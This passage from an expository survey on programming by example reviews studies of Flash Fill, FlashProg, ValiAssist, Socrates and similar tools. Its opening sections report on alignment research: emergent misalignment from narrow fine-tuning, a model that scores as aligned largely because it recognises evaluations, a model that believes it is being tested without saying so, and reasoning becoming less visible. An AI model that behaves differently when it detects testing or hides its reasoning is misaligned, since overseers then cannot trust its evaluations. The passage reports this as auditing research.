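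This kind of training was still unreliable at the end of 2026. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This seems odd given emergent misalignment, in which training on a few thousand narrow examples easily changes a model's behaviour in other contexts. Good behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. But this mostly returned the model to how it had behaved shortly before, which is probably easier than teaching it a character it has never had.

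Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success with specific faults. They set AI agents to find training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged fixes that suited only one. But these faults already had good public tests, and no comparable tests exist for character as a whole.

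### How far does the comparison with programming by example go?

As in programming by example, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are two rules that fit the same examples, and moving the coin creates an input that tells them apart. A single contradicting example removes a rule from a version space, but in training it only reduces the reward for following the rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere.

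Different parts of a trained network can learn different goals. In the CoinRun agent, the component that chose moves had learned to go right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular location. The question of which goal the agent had may therefore have no exact answer.

The biggest difference with language models is how much they have already learned before they see the examples. Flash Fill's preferences come from a ranking that its designers can inspect and change, whereas a language model's preferences come largely from the text it first trained on. The same examples can also affect two models very differently. In *Activation Oracles*, training on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned but had a negligible effect on Gemma-2-9B.

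### Looking for a wrong goal before release

Developers mostly look for wrong goals by testing behaviour in many situations. In January 2026, Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri, its automated auditing tool, and tried to make the tests harder to recognise as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it could recognise them. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

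Some newer methods examine a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found that their "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. That would be a useful early warning, but the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of suspected problems. One language model describes another model's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The describing and reconstructing models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, which tends to make the descriptions more informative but doesn't directly require them to be true. Anthropic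 used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI auditors given these descriptions did better than auditors with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misaligned.

Demand for such methods is growing because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

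## How can people notice that a system has generalised wrongly?

Someone who has just filled a spreadsheet column or replayed a recorded task usually has only the results to check, and a wrong result often looks much like a right one. Anthropic's auditors, by contrast, can examine a model's internal activity before release.

### Errors that look like success

CoScripter, one of the systems in Lau's 2008 account of why programming by demonstration fails, recorded a web task, such as a search for houses, as a list of steps in near-English. The steps had no strict grammar, so CoScripter used rules of thumb to interpret each one. Misreading one step in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong, but CoScripter still reported that the script had completed successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice. When the version space in SMARTedit collapsed, users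 were frustrated too, but they could at least see that the predictions had stopped.

Lau gives no counts, and some of her evidence is informal feedback. The observation is still plausible, because people automate a task so they can stop paying attention to it. She lists supervision as part of the work that automation requires, along with starting the system and teaching it. Users could see what a Sheepdog procedure would do only by running it. The system administrators it was meant for worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk, and 99% accuracy doesn't help much if the remaining 1% can do that.

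Flash Fill shows users its results, but the errors can still be hard to spot. Mayer and colleagues quote an early warning from John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, that Flash Fill could lead to "lots of bad data". He wrote that most of the results would be fine, but users might not notice the exceptions without examining the column very carefully.

A little arithmetic supports him. If a program is wrong on a fraction $p$ of rows, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen rows are all correct is

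$$(1-p)^n.$$

If one row in a hundred is wrong, a user who checks 20 rows has an 82% chance of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the user would have to check 299 rows.

### Previews and outliers

A preview shows users what a program would do to their own data before they accept it. FlashProg, a tool that Mayer and colleagues built for extracting data from documents, colours every passage the current program would extract and repeats the colours in miniature along the scroll bar. In their example, a user extracting the entries of a bibliography sees an unexpected gap between two coloured blocks because the program has cut off the end of an entry, "Springer, 2014."

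That error was easy to see because it left a gap, but others produce ordinary values that a person skimming a column would have no reason to question. *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (Kumar, Guttula and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who wants to shorten dates and gives three examples, one of which turns 07-07-1999 into 07-99. In all three, the first two numbers of the date are the same. For 09-07-1995 the user wanted 07-95, but Excel produced 09-95.

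Software can direct the user's attention to the results most worth checking. *Outlier finding* (Miller and Myers, 2001) introduced a way to do this in LAPIS, an experimental text editor that can select many pieces of text at once from a pattern or a few examples. LAPIS describes each selected piece by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a number follows it, and highlights the pieces furthest from the typical one.

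This works only if the errors are unusual. The program that turned "Alan Kay" into "Kay, K." makes the same mistake in nearly every row, so a wrong row looks typical. The method also depends on features the software can compute. A word such as "program" can refer to software or to a schedule of events, and the two uses may have the same capitalisation, position and neighbouring punctuation.

### Listing every place where a rule applies

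Find and replace raises the same problem in a simpler form. The user writes the rule, so the software infers nothing, but the user still has to know where the rule will apply. Miller and Marshall's *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* collects published mistakes apparently caused by find and replace. A website that seems to have switched its images from TIFF to JPEG contained the phrase "arjpgicial turf", and a Reuters report called the Indian city of Amritsar "AmriCzar".

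Confirming each replacement separately should prevent this, but when nearly every answer is yes, users get bored and start pressing the key without looking. In Miller and Marshall's alternative, users see all the matches with some surrounding text, grouped by similarity, and can accept or skip a whole group. They tested it in 2004 with 16 people, each of whom did two tasks with the groups and two with an ordinary find-and-replace window. The error columns show how many people had at least one mistake in the first version they considered finished.

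| Task | Median time, ordinary | Median time, grouped | Errors, ordinary | Errors, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change M to Monday, but only in exam dates | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Change question marks to the right quotation marks or apostrophes | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Remove the asterisk from "figure*", except in two commands | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Change "labor" to "labour", but not in "elaborate" or "laboratory" | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

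Grouping made people significantly faster and more accurate on the first task, where a well-chosen search produced 97 matches in 11 groups. It made them significantly slower on the second task, because they had to read whole sentences to choose the right mark and the list showed only fragments. The other differences could be due to chance, so listing matches did not improve accuracy in general.

A list of matches also omits the places where the rule should have applied but didn't. Someone who searches for "labor" as a whole word won't see "labored" in the list. The software could search more loosely and show near misses, but the user would have many more entries to check.

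### Reading the rule

All these methods show users what a rule does to particular pieces of text. If users can read the rule itself, they may notice a problem that their data doesn't reveal. For example, the person shortening dates would notice the mistake on reading "keep the first and last numbers", even if the day and month were the same number in every date in the column.

The rule has to be readable, though. SMARTedit users complained to Lau's team about instructions like "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold". They also wanted summaries such as "delete all hyperlinks" instead of a series of small editing steps. Microsoft had a similar problem with a feature of PowerShell, its command-line tool, that learns from examples how to extract data from text. When expert users asked to see what it had learned, the company added an option to display the learned program, but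 one user's reply suggested that it was too hard to understand.

FlashProg translates programs into English with templates. A literal translation of one small program would be "extract the string between the beginning of the second line and the end of the second line". Another template matches this pattern and shortens it to "extract the second line". People must write these templates by hand and revise them whenever the programming language changes. The shorter phrases can also hide parts of the program, so FlashProg lets users switch to the full code.

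Even an accurate translation of a program can be hard to judge. FlashProg's first program for extracting the authors from a bibliography entry stopped at the "first occurrence of the end of Camel Case in the second line". Camel case usually means words joined together with internal capitals, as in "FlashFill", but FlashProg also applies the term to a single capitalised name such as "Wang". The correct program stopped at the first full stop after such a word, and Mayer and colleagues concede that this logic would not be obvious even to a programmer. Only 13 of the 29 people in their study opened the program view when it was available.

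Early versions of Miller and Marshall's interface labelled each group of matches with its shared features, such as "just before Punctuation", but users found the labels unreadable. Showing the matches themselves worked better, although it has the same limits as checking particular cases.

### Warning that the examples are ambiguous

Software can check examples for ambiguity before it infers a program from them. Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise five coincidences that often leave examples open to more than one interpretation.

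| What the examples have in common | Examples | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Copied pieces of equal length | AB_CD_123 → CD123; BDG_SJKL_535 → SJKL535 | The end of the output is the last three characters, or everything after the second underscore |
| Same position | Mohan Kumar → Kumar; Merve Williams → Williams | Everything from the seventh character, or everything after the space |
| Same text | 19-11-1995 → 19/11, and another date in November | Always write 11, or copy the month |
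| Same type of character | A1B-123-A2BD → 123BD; 1A-53-GGAK → 53AK | The output starts with the number, or with whatever is between the hyphens |
| Text that occurs twice in the input | K 1 TFR 1 → 1; Y 2 ECN 2 → 2 | The first occurrence, or the second |

The network identified each kind with 99% or 100% accuracy, but the researchers generated the test and training examples by the same procedure. Real users' examples may be less tidy.

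Kumar and colleagues also describe six tasks in which three examples contained at least one of these coincidences. PROSE, Microsoft's toolkit for programming by example, got a new input wrong in all six, and Excel did so in four. In one task, the examples added "Mr." to the first names of Mohan Mrinesh, Abhil Mritha and Johny Mrendash. Both systems took "Mr" from the first two letters of the surname, so they turned Ramesh Bansal into "Ba. Ramesh". A fourth example, which turned John Sharma into "Mr. John", corrected both systems, and a well-chosen fourth example also worked in the other five tasks.

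The researchers selected these illustrations and did not test whether ordinary users would know how to respond to a warning. Users would have to decide which warnings matter. The "Mr." examples triggered four, including one that part of the output was always the same, which was what the user wanted. Examples can also be unclear without triggering a warning. A user who wants "Dr." for people with doctorates and "Mr." for everyone else could give three examples that include nobody with a doctorate, and none of the five categories covers a missing condition.

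### When should a correction apply again?

Missing conditions are a particular problem when a system infers a rule from one correction. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with instructors who check AI-written feedback on students' programs before the students see it. Suppose an instructor edits one message to invite the student to office hours. The edit shows what to add but not which other students to invite. The instructor may want to invite everyone, or only those whose code is badly broken.

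ValiAssist uses GPT-4o to propose several rules of the form "when this is true, make this change". It runs each rule on the original message and favours the one whose result is closest to the instructor's edit. This tests the change reasonably well but tests the condition very weakly, because "the code has severe problems" and "the student submitted some code" are both true of that message.

The instructor therefore has to check how the rule applies to other messages. ValiAssist shows which parts of the condition each message meets and highlights the words or code that it counted as evidence. It also collects the passages that matched a phrase such as "severe issues" and groups similar ones, so that the instructor can mark some as good or bad examples of the phrase. In one scenario, an instructor notices that a rule about code examples has missed those written inside a sentence, an omission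 that a list of matches would not show, and adds a few of them as examples.

In a technical test, two of the researchers wrote down the purpose of each of 40 edits, then judged whether that purpose called for a change in each of six other messages. ValiAssist's rules matched these judgements in 68% of the 240 cases. Yet the same two researchers had read the rules and rated them 4.17 out of 5 for correctness on average, so a rule can seem correct to a reader and still apply to the wrong messages. A language model that worked from the researchers' own descriptions matched their judgements in only 65% of cases, which suggests that inferring the purpose of an edit was not the only difficulty.

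Sixteen people with teaching experience then tried ValiAssist and a version in which the criteria were ordinary sentences. The researchers sampled the messages that participants had approved and checked them against each participant's own criteria. The messages met 91% of the criteria on average with ValiAssist, compared with 57% with the other version. Participants did not approve significantly more messages with ValiAssist, but they ran their rules 49 times in total instead of 26, reviewed about 6 proposed changes after each run instead of 10, and revised their criteria more often.

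In another task, participants had four minutes to repair each of two faulty rules. Their repaired rules were right in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with ordinary sentences. This is good evidence that the display helps people find the cause of a problem, but the researchers had already told participants that the rules were faulty. The approved messages are better evidence about noticing errors, although no real students were going to read them and participants used each version for only about half an hour.

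### Feeling sure and being right

Participants also felt more confident with ValiAssist, but their confidence was a poor measure of how well they were doing. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence in repairing rules at 5.2 with ValiAssist and 4.1 with ordinary sentences, yet they were less than half as accurate with ordinary sentences. One participant using ordinary sentences wrote five criteria, never looked at them again, and kept accepting changes even when the messages violated most of them.

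Other studies also found that people judged their own work unreliably. In the FlashProg study, more confident people tended to make fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and could have been due to chance. Miller and Marshall's percentages imply that 28 of the 63 results that participants declared finished still contained a mistake. Participants only had to say when they were done, which is how most people stop checking a spreadsheet. Asking users whether they trust a tool therefore can't replace counting the errors they missed.

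### Correct on every example, wrong on the next row

The examples can also be wrong. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, studied what happens when someone deliberately alters one, as a person with access to a shared spreadsheet could. The effect depends on how many examples distinguish the intended program from a rival program. If only one does, changing its output to match the rival's means that the rival fits every example and the intended program does not.

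In eight tasks that Si and Zhang chose for this weakness, altering one example reduced accuracy on later inputs from 100% to 0%. Random typing errors did damage in only about 10% of trials, since a typo rarely matches the output of another sensible program. In an outside collection of tasks, altering one example affected only 8 of the 141 tasks the system could handle. On 20 tasks built to have the weakness, the accuracy of three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also fell from 100% to 0%. This is unsurprising, because the altered examples support a different rule.

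Si and Zhang tried to recover the intended program by dividing the examples into separate groups, inferring a program from each, and choosing the behaviour that most of these programs shared. After one alteration, this worked for all 30 of the simple tasks they had generated with the weakness. In the outside collection, it produced the intended behaviour in 129 of 141 tasks, slightly fewer than the 133 that the alteration had not harmed, presumably because some groups contained too few examples to identify the program. On a public benchmark, when two of the three examples in each task were wrong, the method failed on all 79 tasks. Si and Zhang conclude that weakly specified tasks need more examples or an explicit warning that they are ambiguous.

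Checking the results on the visible rows more carefully would not solve this problem. If two programs are observationally equivalent on those rows, any check of the results that one passes, the other passes too, so the checks give no reason to prefer either. The earlier calculation about 299 rows applies to rows the user has not checked only if they come from the same source as the checked ones, so it would not apply if next month's file contained a new date format.

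The program that counted slashes in Ben Zorn's list of web pages got every row right, so a preview would have looked perfect and an outlier detector would have had no error to highlight. To find the problem, he would have had to read the program or try it on other pages.

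## Which questions and corrections recover the intended program?

To catch the slash-counting program, Zorn would have had to think of the right page to try, but a system that has several programs to choose from can look for such inputs itself. Mayer and colleagues credit this idea to a 2010 paper by Susmit Jha, Sumit Gulwani and others. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The system finds two programs that fit all the examples but behave differently elsewhere.
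2. It searches for a distinguishing input, on which the two programs give different results.
3. It asks the user what the output for that input should be.
4. It discards every program that gives a different output and starts again, until the remaining programs all behave alike.

In Kudasov's small arithmetic language, four programs turn 2 into 4. The table shows what each gives for two other inputs.

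| Question | $4$ | $x+2$ | $2x$ | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should 0 become? | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What should 3 become? | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the user means one of these programs, asking about 3 always identifies it. Asking about 0 may leave both $2x$ and $x^2$.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes such loops as a dialogue between a learner and an *oracle*, which is anything that answers the learner's queries. It is usually an automatic checker but can be a person. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) lists several kinds of query, including a request for an input on which the proposed program goes wrong. To answer that request, a person has to find an error first. If the system finds a distinguishing input instead, the person only has to give the output for it.

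### Why an even split is best

A series of $n$ yes-or-no questions has at most $2^n$ possible sequences of answers. The questions can't distinguish two programs that imply the same sequence, so they can separate at most $2^n$ programs, or 1,024 with ten questions.

To get close to that limit, the system has to ask questions that each split the remaining programs about evenly. If 1,000 programs are equally likely, a question that divides them 500 to 500 removes half of them whatever the answer, and ten such questions are enough. A question that separates one program from the other 999 will almost always remove only that one, and a system that asked only such questions would need about 500 on average. When a ranking gives some programs a higher probability than others, the system should try to halve the total probability instead of the number of programs.

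Sometimes no question about a single output splits the candidates evenly. Suppose one candidate copies all 100 rows of a column unchanged, and 100 others each change a different row. Seven yes-or-no answers could in principle separate these 101 programs, but asking for one row's output tests only one possible exception. A user who wants a plain copy would have to confirm every row. "Should any of the first 50 rows change?" would split the candidates almost evenly, but to answer it the user has to consider the program's behaviour on many inputs instead of giving one output. Jha and Seshia relate the speed of these question-and-answer loops to the *teaching dimension*, a measure from learning theory of how many examples it takes to single out a rule from its rivals.

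### Questions about the user's own file

FlashProg, the data-extraction tool by Mayer and colleagues, asks the user about passages in the document they are working on. It takes its highest-ranked program, swaps parts of it for up to ten likely alternatives, runs the resulting programs on the document, and asks about the first place where their results differ. In a bibliography, for example, it asks whether to extract "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can choose either passage or neither, and FlashProg treats the answer as another example.

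These questions are easy to understand because they concern real data, but they can't reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the document. If the right passage is missing from the choices, the user has to mark it by hand.

Mayer and colleagues tested this with 29 people, most of them experienced programmers. Each person extracted data from three files: a list of bank addresses, Amazon's search results for "chair", and a log from bioinformatics experiments. They used a different interface for each file: a basic one, one with a program browser, and one that asked questions. The browser described the program in English and let people replace parts of it. Which interface went with which file varied between groups. The researchers had picked out 31 values that needed particular care, and they counted how many of these each person got wrong. They did not tell participants about their errors.

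| | Browsing programs | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, compared with the basic interface | Fewer (p = 0.06) | Fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Time, compared with the basic interface | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| People who used the feature | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| People who rated it the more useful of the two | 4 | 15 |

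The evidence for asking questions is fairly good. Mayer and colleagues also call the effect of browsing significant, although its p-value of 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The cause of that effect is also unclear, since fewer than half the participants opened the browser, and most of those who did open it never reported using its list of alternatives. The researchers suggest that people with the browser may have looked at the screen for longer, but the completion times don't show this. More than 50 other people quit the study before the end, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

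Participants preferred the questions, probably because the browser helps only people who have already noticed a mistake, as Mayer and colleagues suggest. Participants were also somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07), but no more willing to trust the program on other files. Their caution was sensible because every question came from the file they were working on.

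### Multiple-choice questions about behaviour

Asking the user for an output works badly when the output is laborious to produce. If the most informative input is a photograph of a crowd, the user has to mark every face correctly. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Socrates that instead describes a situation and offers the user a few possible behaviours to choose from.

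In their main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photo collection except her own. She edits one photograph to show this. But in that photograph she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest to the left, so at least four programs fit. Socrates asks her to imagine a photograph of three people:

- Alice is blonde and smiling, and is not furthest left.
- Person X is smiling but not blonde, and is furthest left.
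- Person Y is blonde but not smiling, and is not furthest left.

It then asks which faces should stay unblurred.

| Program | Faces left unblurred | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone who isn't Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone who isn't furthest left | X | None of the above |

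A question of this kind consists of a condition $\phi$ on the input, here the description of the photograph, and possible results $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_k$, which are the answers the user chooses from. Barnaby and colleagues call the question valid if every candidate program fits exactly one answer. If a program fit more than one, the user's choice would not settle whether to keep it. If a program fit none, it might be the intended one, and the user would then have no correct answer to choose.

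A valid question can still be useless, for example if nearly all the programs fit the same answer. The researchers therefore measure a question's *disambiguation power*, the share of programs it is certain to remove whatever the user answers. If $H$ is the set of candidates and $H_i$ the set of those that fit answer $i$, the power of question $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{DP}(Q) = 1 - \max_i \frac{|H_i|}{|H|}.$$

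In Alice's case each answer fits one program out of four, so the power is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. No four-answer question can do better, because at least one answer must fit a quarter of the programs or more. Without Person Y in the photograph, the programs for "isn't Alice" and "isn't blonde" would both leave only Alice unblurred. One answer would then fit two of the four programs, and the power would fall to 0.5.

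Ideally, Socrates would maximise this power minus a penalty for complexity, since a question that separates everything is no help if nobody can follow it. Searching for the best situation and the best answers together would take too long, so it works in stages:

1. For each pair of programs, it works out conditions under which they must give different results.
2. It combines some of these conditions into one situation that separates as many pairs as possible without becoming too complicated.
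3. It groups the programs that behave alike in that situation, then merges the groups into at most four of roughly equal size.
4. It finds a short condition that sets each group apart from the others, and GPT-4o puts the question into English.

Nothing checks the translation in the last step, though Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of a mistake negligible. The number of questions roughly doubled when the researchers used any condition that separated a single pair of programs, instead of choosing the situation carefully. Grouping programs at random in the third step raised the number by 84%.

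### Perfect answers and human answers

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: rearranging tables, restructuring nested JSON data, editing batches of photographs and searching for photographs. Each task began with two examples and a set of candidate programs. A simulated user answered all of Socrates's questions correctly. Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks, usually after four to six questions.

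Of two earlier methods, SampleSy found the intended program in 77.5% of the table and JSON tasks, and LearnSy in 76.2%. SampleSy failed on more than a third of the JSON tasks. SmartLabel, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, found the intended program in 85.5% of the photograph tasks. With these methods, the user gives outputs for inputs from a fixed collection until the remaining programs agree on every input in it. The method then picks one of those programs at random, which may differ from the intended program on an input outside the collection.

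The test counted that as a failure even if the program handled the whole collection correctly, which is too strict for someone who only wants to edit the photographs they already have. The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers prove that their method must find the intended program if that program is among the candidates and the user never answers wrongly, and the test guaranteed both. The test does add evidence that the software's shortcuts, such as considering only a sample of the candidates at a time, did no harm.

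Human users made mistakes in a study where eighteen computer science students answered multiple-choice questions from Socrates in some tasks and supplied outputs for the older methods in others.

| Task | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, supplying outputs | Seconds, multiple choice | Seconds, supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
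| Editing photographs | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Searching photographs | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall gain in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The difference in time is significant only for tables, which people had to type out in full by hand. When people supplied outputs, their mistakes were often simple slips. One student miscounted the messages sent to an address, and another missed a partly hidden bicycle in the background of a photograph.

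Even 88.5% accuracy is worrying for a method that permanently discards programs after each answer. If mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would answer four questions in a row correctly with probability $0.885^4$, or about 61%. At 64.1% accuracy, the probability would be about 17%. The true probabilities are probably somewhat higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult tasks, but they are far below the 100% in the simulated test. All the participants also had programming experience, and people without any might find the questions harder.

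### When the program misreads a photograph

When a program uses a neural network to interpret photographs, a user's correct answer can eliminate the right program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a cropped picture of every person holding a baseball bat. For one photograph, the user correctly supplies three cropped pictures, but the network misses the bat held by the person in the middle, so the right program produces only two. Because its output doesn't match the user's example, an ordinary system discards the program.

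SmartLabel avoids this by using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces the network's single predicted label with a set of possible labels that contains the true one with high probability. A program remains a candidate if at least one combination of these labels would make its output match the user's.

Suppose a user wants to count the handwritten amounts above 5 in a ledger. The network reads the four digits as 3, then 0 or 8, then 6 or 9, then 7. The user reads the second digit as 0 and gives the correct count as 2. All four programs below could produce that count.

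| Digits the program counts | Possible counts | If the second digit is 0 | If the second digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| From 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

SmartLabel can now ask about the image as well as the task. If it asks what the second digit is, the answer 0 rules out the "7 or 8" program, and the answer 8 rules out "above 5" and "below 4", so the question is certain to remove at least one of the four programs. Asking about the third digit is worse, because if the answer is 9, all four programs can still give a count of 2. After the answer 0 for the second digit, three programs remain, so SmartLabel needs to ask more questions.

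Keeping more programs leaves more to rule out, but SmartLabel still needed only 4.9 rounds on average. It found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, while earlier methods that treated the network's guesses as fact found it in at most 65%. SmartLabel scored lower in the later comparison with Socrates, probably because the tasks were different and the test was stricter, requiring the right behaviour on every possible input.

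Socrates avoids some of this trouble by describing an imaginary photograph in words, so the network has no image to misread. But neither tool improves the network, so when the chosen program runs on the rest of the collection, it will still leave out people whose bats the network fails to detect.

### Examples that cover every input

A question about one input, real or imagined, does not settle what the program does on other inputs. *Synthesis with Abstract Examples* (Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav) illustrates this with a user who types messages in Excel, such as "Hi Diane, please come to my office at" followed by a time. Flash Fill offers to complete the column, but the program it has inferred writes an "H" followed by the second letter of the person's name, which gives "Hi" for Diane but "Ho" for Robert.

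Their system would show the user what the program does to a whole class of names at once. An *abstract example* uses variables for the parts of the input that can change. Simplified, the one for this program is

$$a_0\,a_1\,A_2 \;\to\; \text{H}\,a_1\;\,a_0\,a_1\,A_2,\ \ldots$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are any two characters and $A_2$ is the rest of the name, however long. The $a_1$ after the "H" shows that the greeting depends on the name. The user rejects it and supplies a *counterexample*, an input with the right output on which the program fails. The system then looks for another program. If the user accepts an abstract example, the system keeps only programs that behave that way on every input it covers. Once the accepted abstract examples cover all possible inputs, the program must be correct everywhere, provided the user judged each one correctly.

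To produce an abstract example, the system starts with a real one and replaces one character at a time with something more general. After each change, a solver checks that the statement still holds for the program. This works for the fairly simple languages that Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues used. But *CodeARC* (2025), which tests how well language models can infer hidden functions, notes that no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same results. It therefore uses tools that search for inputs on which the two functions differ, and these tools can miss such inputs. Socrates is similarly limited because it analyses loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

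Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues compared their system with one in which the user says only whether the whole program is right and, if not, gives a counterexample. The test programs manipulated rows of eight ones and zeros. For the 50 hardest, abstract examples cut the average number of ordinary examples needed from 10.3 to 6.6. However, the study used a solver in place of human users, so it doesn't show whether people can judge abstract examples reliably. People might also have to judge many of them, since a complete set for one of these programs contained 13 on average. Text tasks seemed to need fewer. The manager's message needed two abstract examples, though a program that picked out particular characters from several columns needed between six and seven.

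### Explaining a demonstration in words

All of these systems make the user wait for the right question. People can also volunteer the missing information by explaining their actions as they demonstrate them. Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, tested this with 20 competitive football players who had to teach a computer a tactic.

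Each player wore a headset that showed virtual teammates and opponents on a real lawn, and acted out the tactic twice while explaining it aloud. A vision-language model turned images from the recording, a log of the player's actions and a transcript into a program. The system then showed the player a flow chart of the program, followed by an avatar that carried out the tactic and explained each step. Players could correct the program once after seeing the flow chart and once after watching the avatar, by speaking and marking places on the chart or the field.

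Before any corrections, the avatar's play earned an average of 70% of the points on a checklist that the players scored themselves. The system's flow charts contained 77% of the boxes and arrows that the players thought they should. After feedback, the flow-chart score rose by an average of 17 percentage points among the 12 players in that comparison (p = 0.03). The score for the avatar's play rose by 7 points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Players drew the "correct" flow chart only after seeing the system's versions, which may have influenced what they drew.

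Seven of the 20 players saw no improvement on either measure. For four of them, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't show the player which one. Two others wanted the avatar to run along a curve, which the available commands couldn't express. The last player ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short.

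In the most revealing failure, a player demonstrating how to lure an opponent away moved to the side of the field while staying close to a teammate, but mentioned only the move to the side. The resulting program allowed the avatar to stand anywhere on that side, even near the goal and far from the teammate. A distinguishing input would have been easy to construct by showing the player two positions on that side, one near the teammate and one near the goal, and asking whether both were acceptable. The system did not ask because it had no way to detect that the instructions were ambiguous.

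What players explained seemed to matter. Of the ten whose programs scored above 80%, nine had stated the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if things went differently, such as passing when an opponent blocks the shot. This fits the idea that words are most useful for the reasons and conditions that a recording leaves out. But the study was small and had no group that demonstrated without speaking, so it can't show how much the narration added.

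### When no question can help

Questions can only select from the programs a system can search. No question could have led the Flash Fill prototype to Zorn's rule, because its language could not express that rule. Sometimes the user's answer at least reveals that the intended program is missing. If the user wants 2 to become 4 and 3 to become 7, none of the four arithmetic programs fits, so the system can detect that it has failed.

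Multiple-choice questions can hide such a failure. Suppose Alice wants to blur strangers but leave her friends visible, and she imagines X and Y as friends. She would choose "None of the above", since all three faces should stay clear. If the four programs in the table were the only candidates, Socrates would then select the program that blurs everyone except the person furthest left. Socrates requires every candidate program to fit an answer, but the user's goal may still fit none. A separate "something else" option that no candidate fits would let the system detect that its list was incomplete.

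Even when the list of candidate programs includes the right one, a mistaken answer can make the system discard it and settle on another that agrees with everything the user has said. Later questions can't bring the right program back, because the system asks only about differences between the programs that remain. Repeating a question in another form could catch some mistakes, but each repetition uses up an answer that could have narrowed the list.

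People also may not have decided what they want. Alice may never have considered whether to blur a face on a poster in the background. If a question forces her to choose, the system will treat her answer as a firm rule, even though she might answer differently after seeing the result. Kim and colleagues ran into this difficulty when designing their study, so they asked players to keep their feedback consistent with their original demonstrations, even if they thought of a better tactic. This let them measure improvement against a fixed goal, but people using such a system outside a study can change their minds.

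## How can a misread drawing be caught and corrected?

Questions about programs rely on the system having received the user's examples correctly. With a drawing, the system may misread the input itself. If it takes a circle for a square, it may then ask sensible questions about the wrong shape. Mankoff, Hudson and Abowd (2000), in *Interaction Techniques for Ambiguity Resolution in Recognition-Based Interfaces*, surveyed how programs that recognise human input let people correct such errors. Most either had the user repeat the input or offered a choice of readings.

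### Redrawing, or choosing from a list

*Proposal of a model and architecture for handling ambiguity in recognition-based input* (Mankoff, 1999) illustrates the choice with Burlap, a simplified version of Landay's SILK. The user sketches buttons and scroll bars, and Burlap makes them work. When a small shape could be a checkbox or a radio button (which lets people pick only one option from a group), Burlap opens a menu beside the drawing so the user can select the right one.

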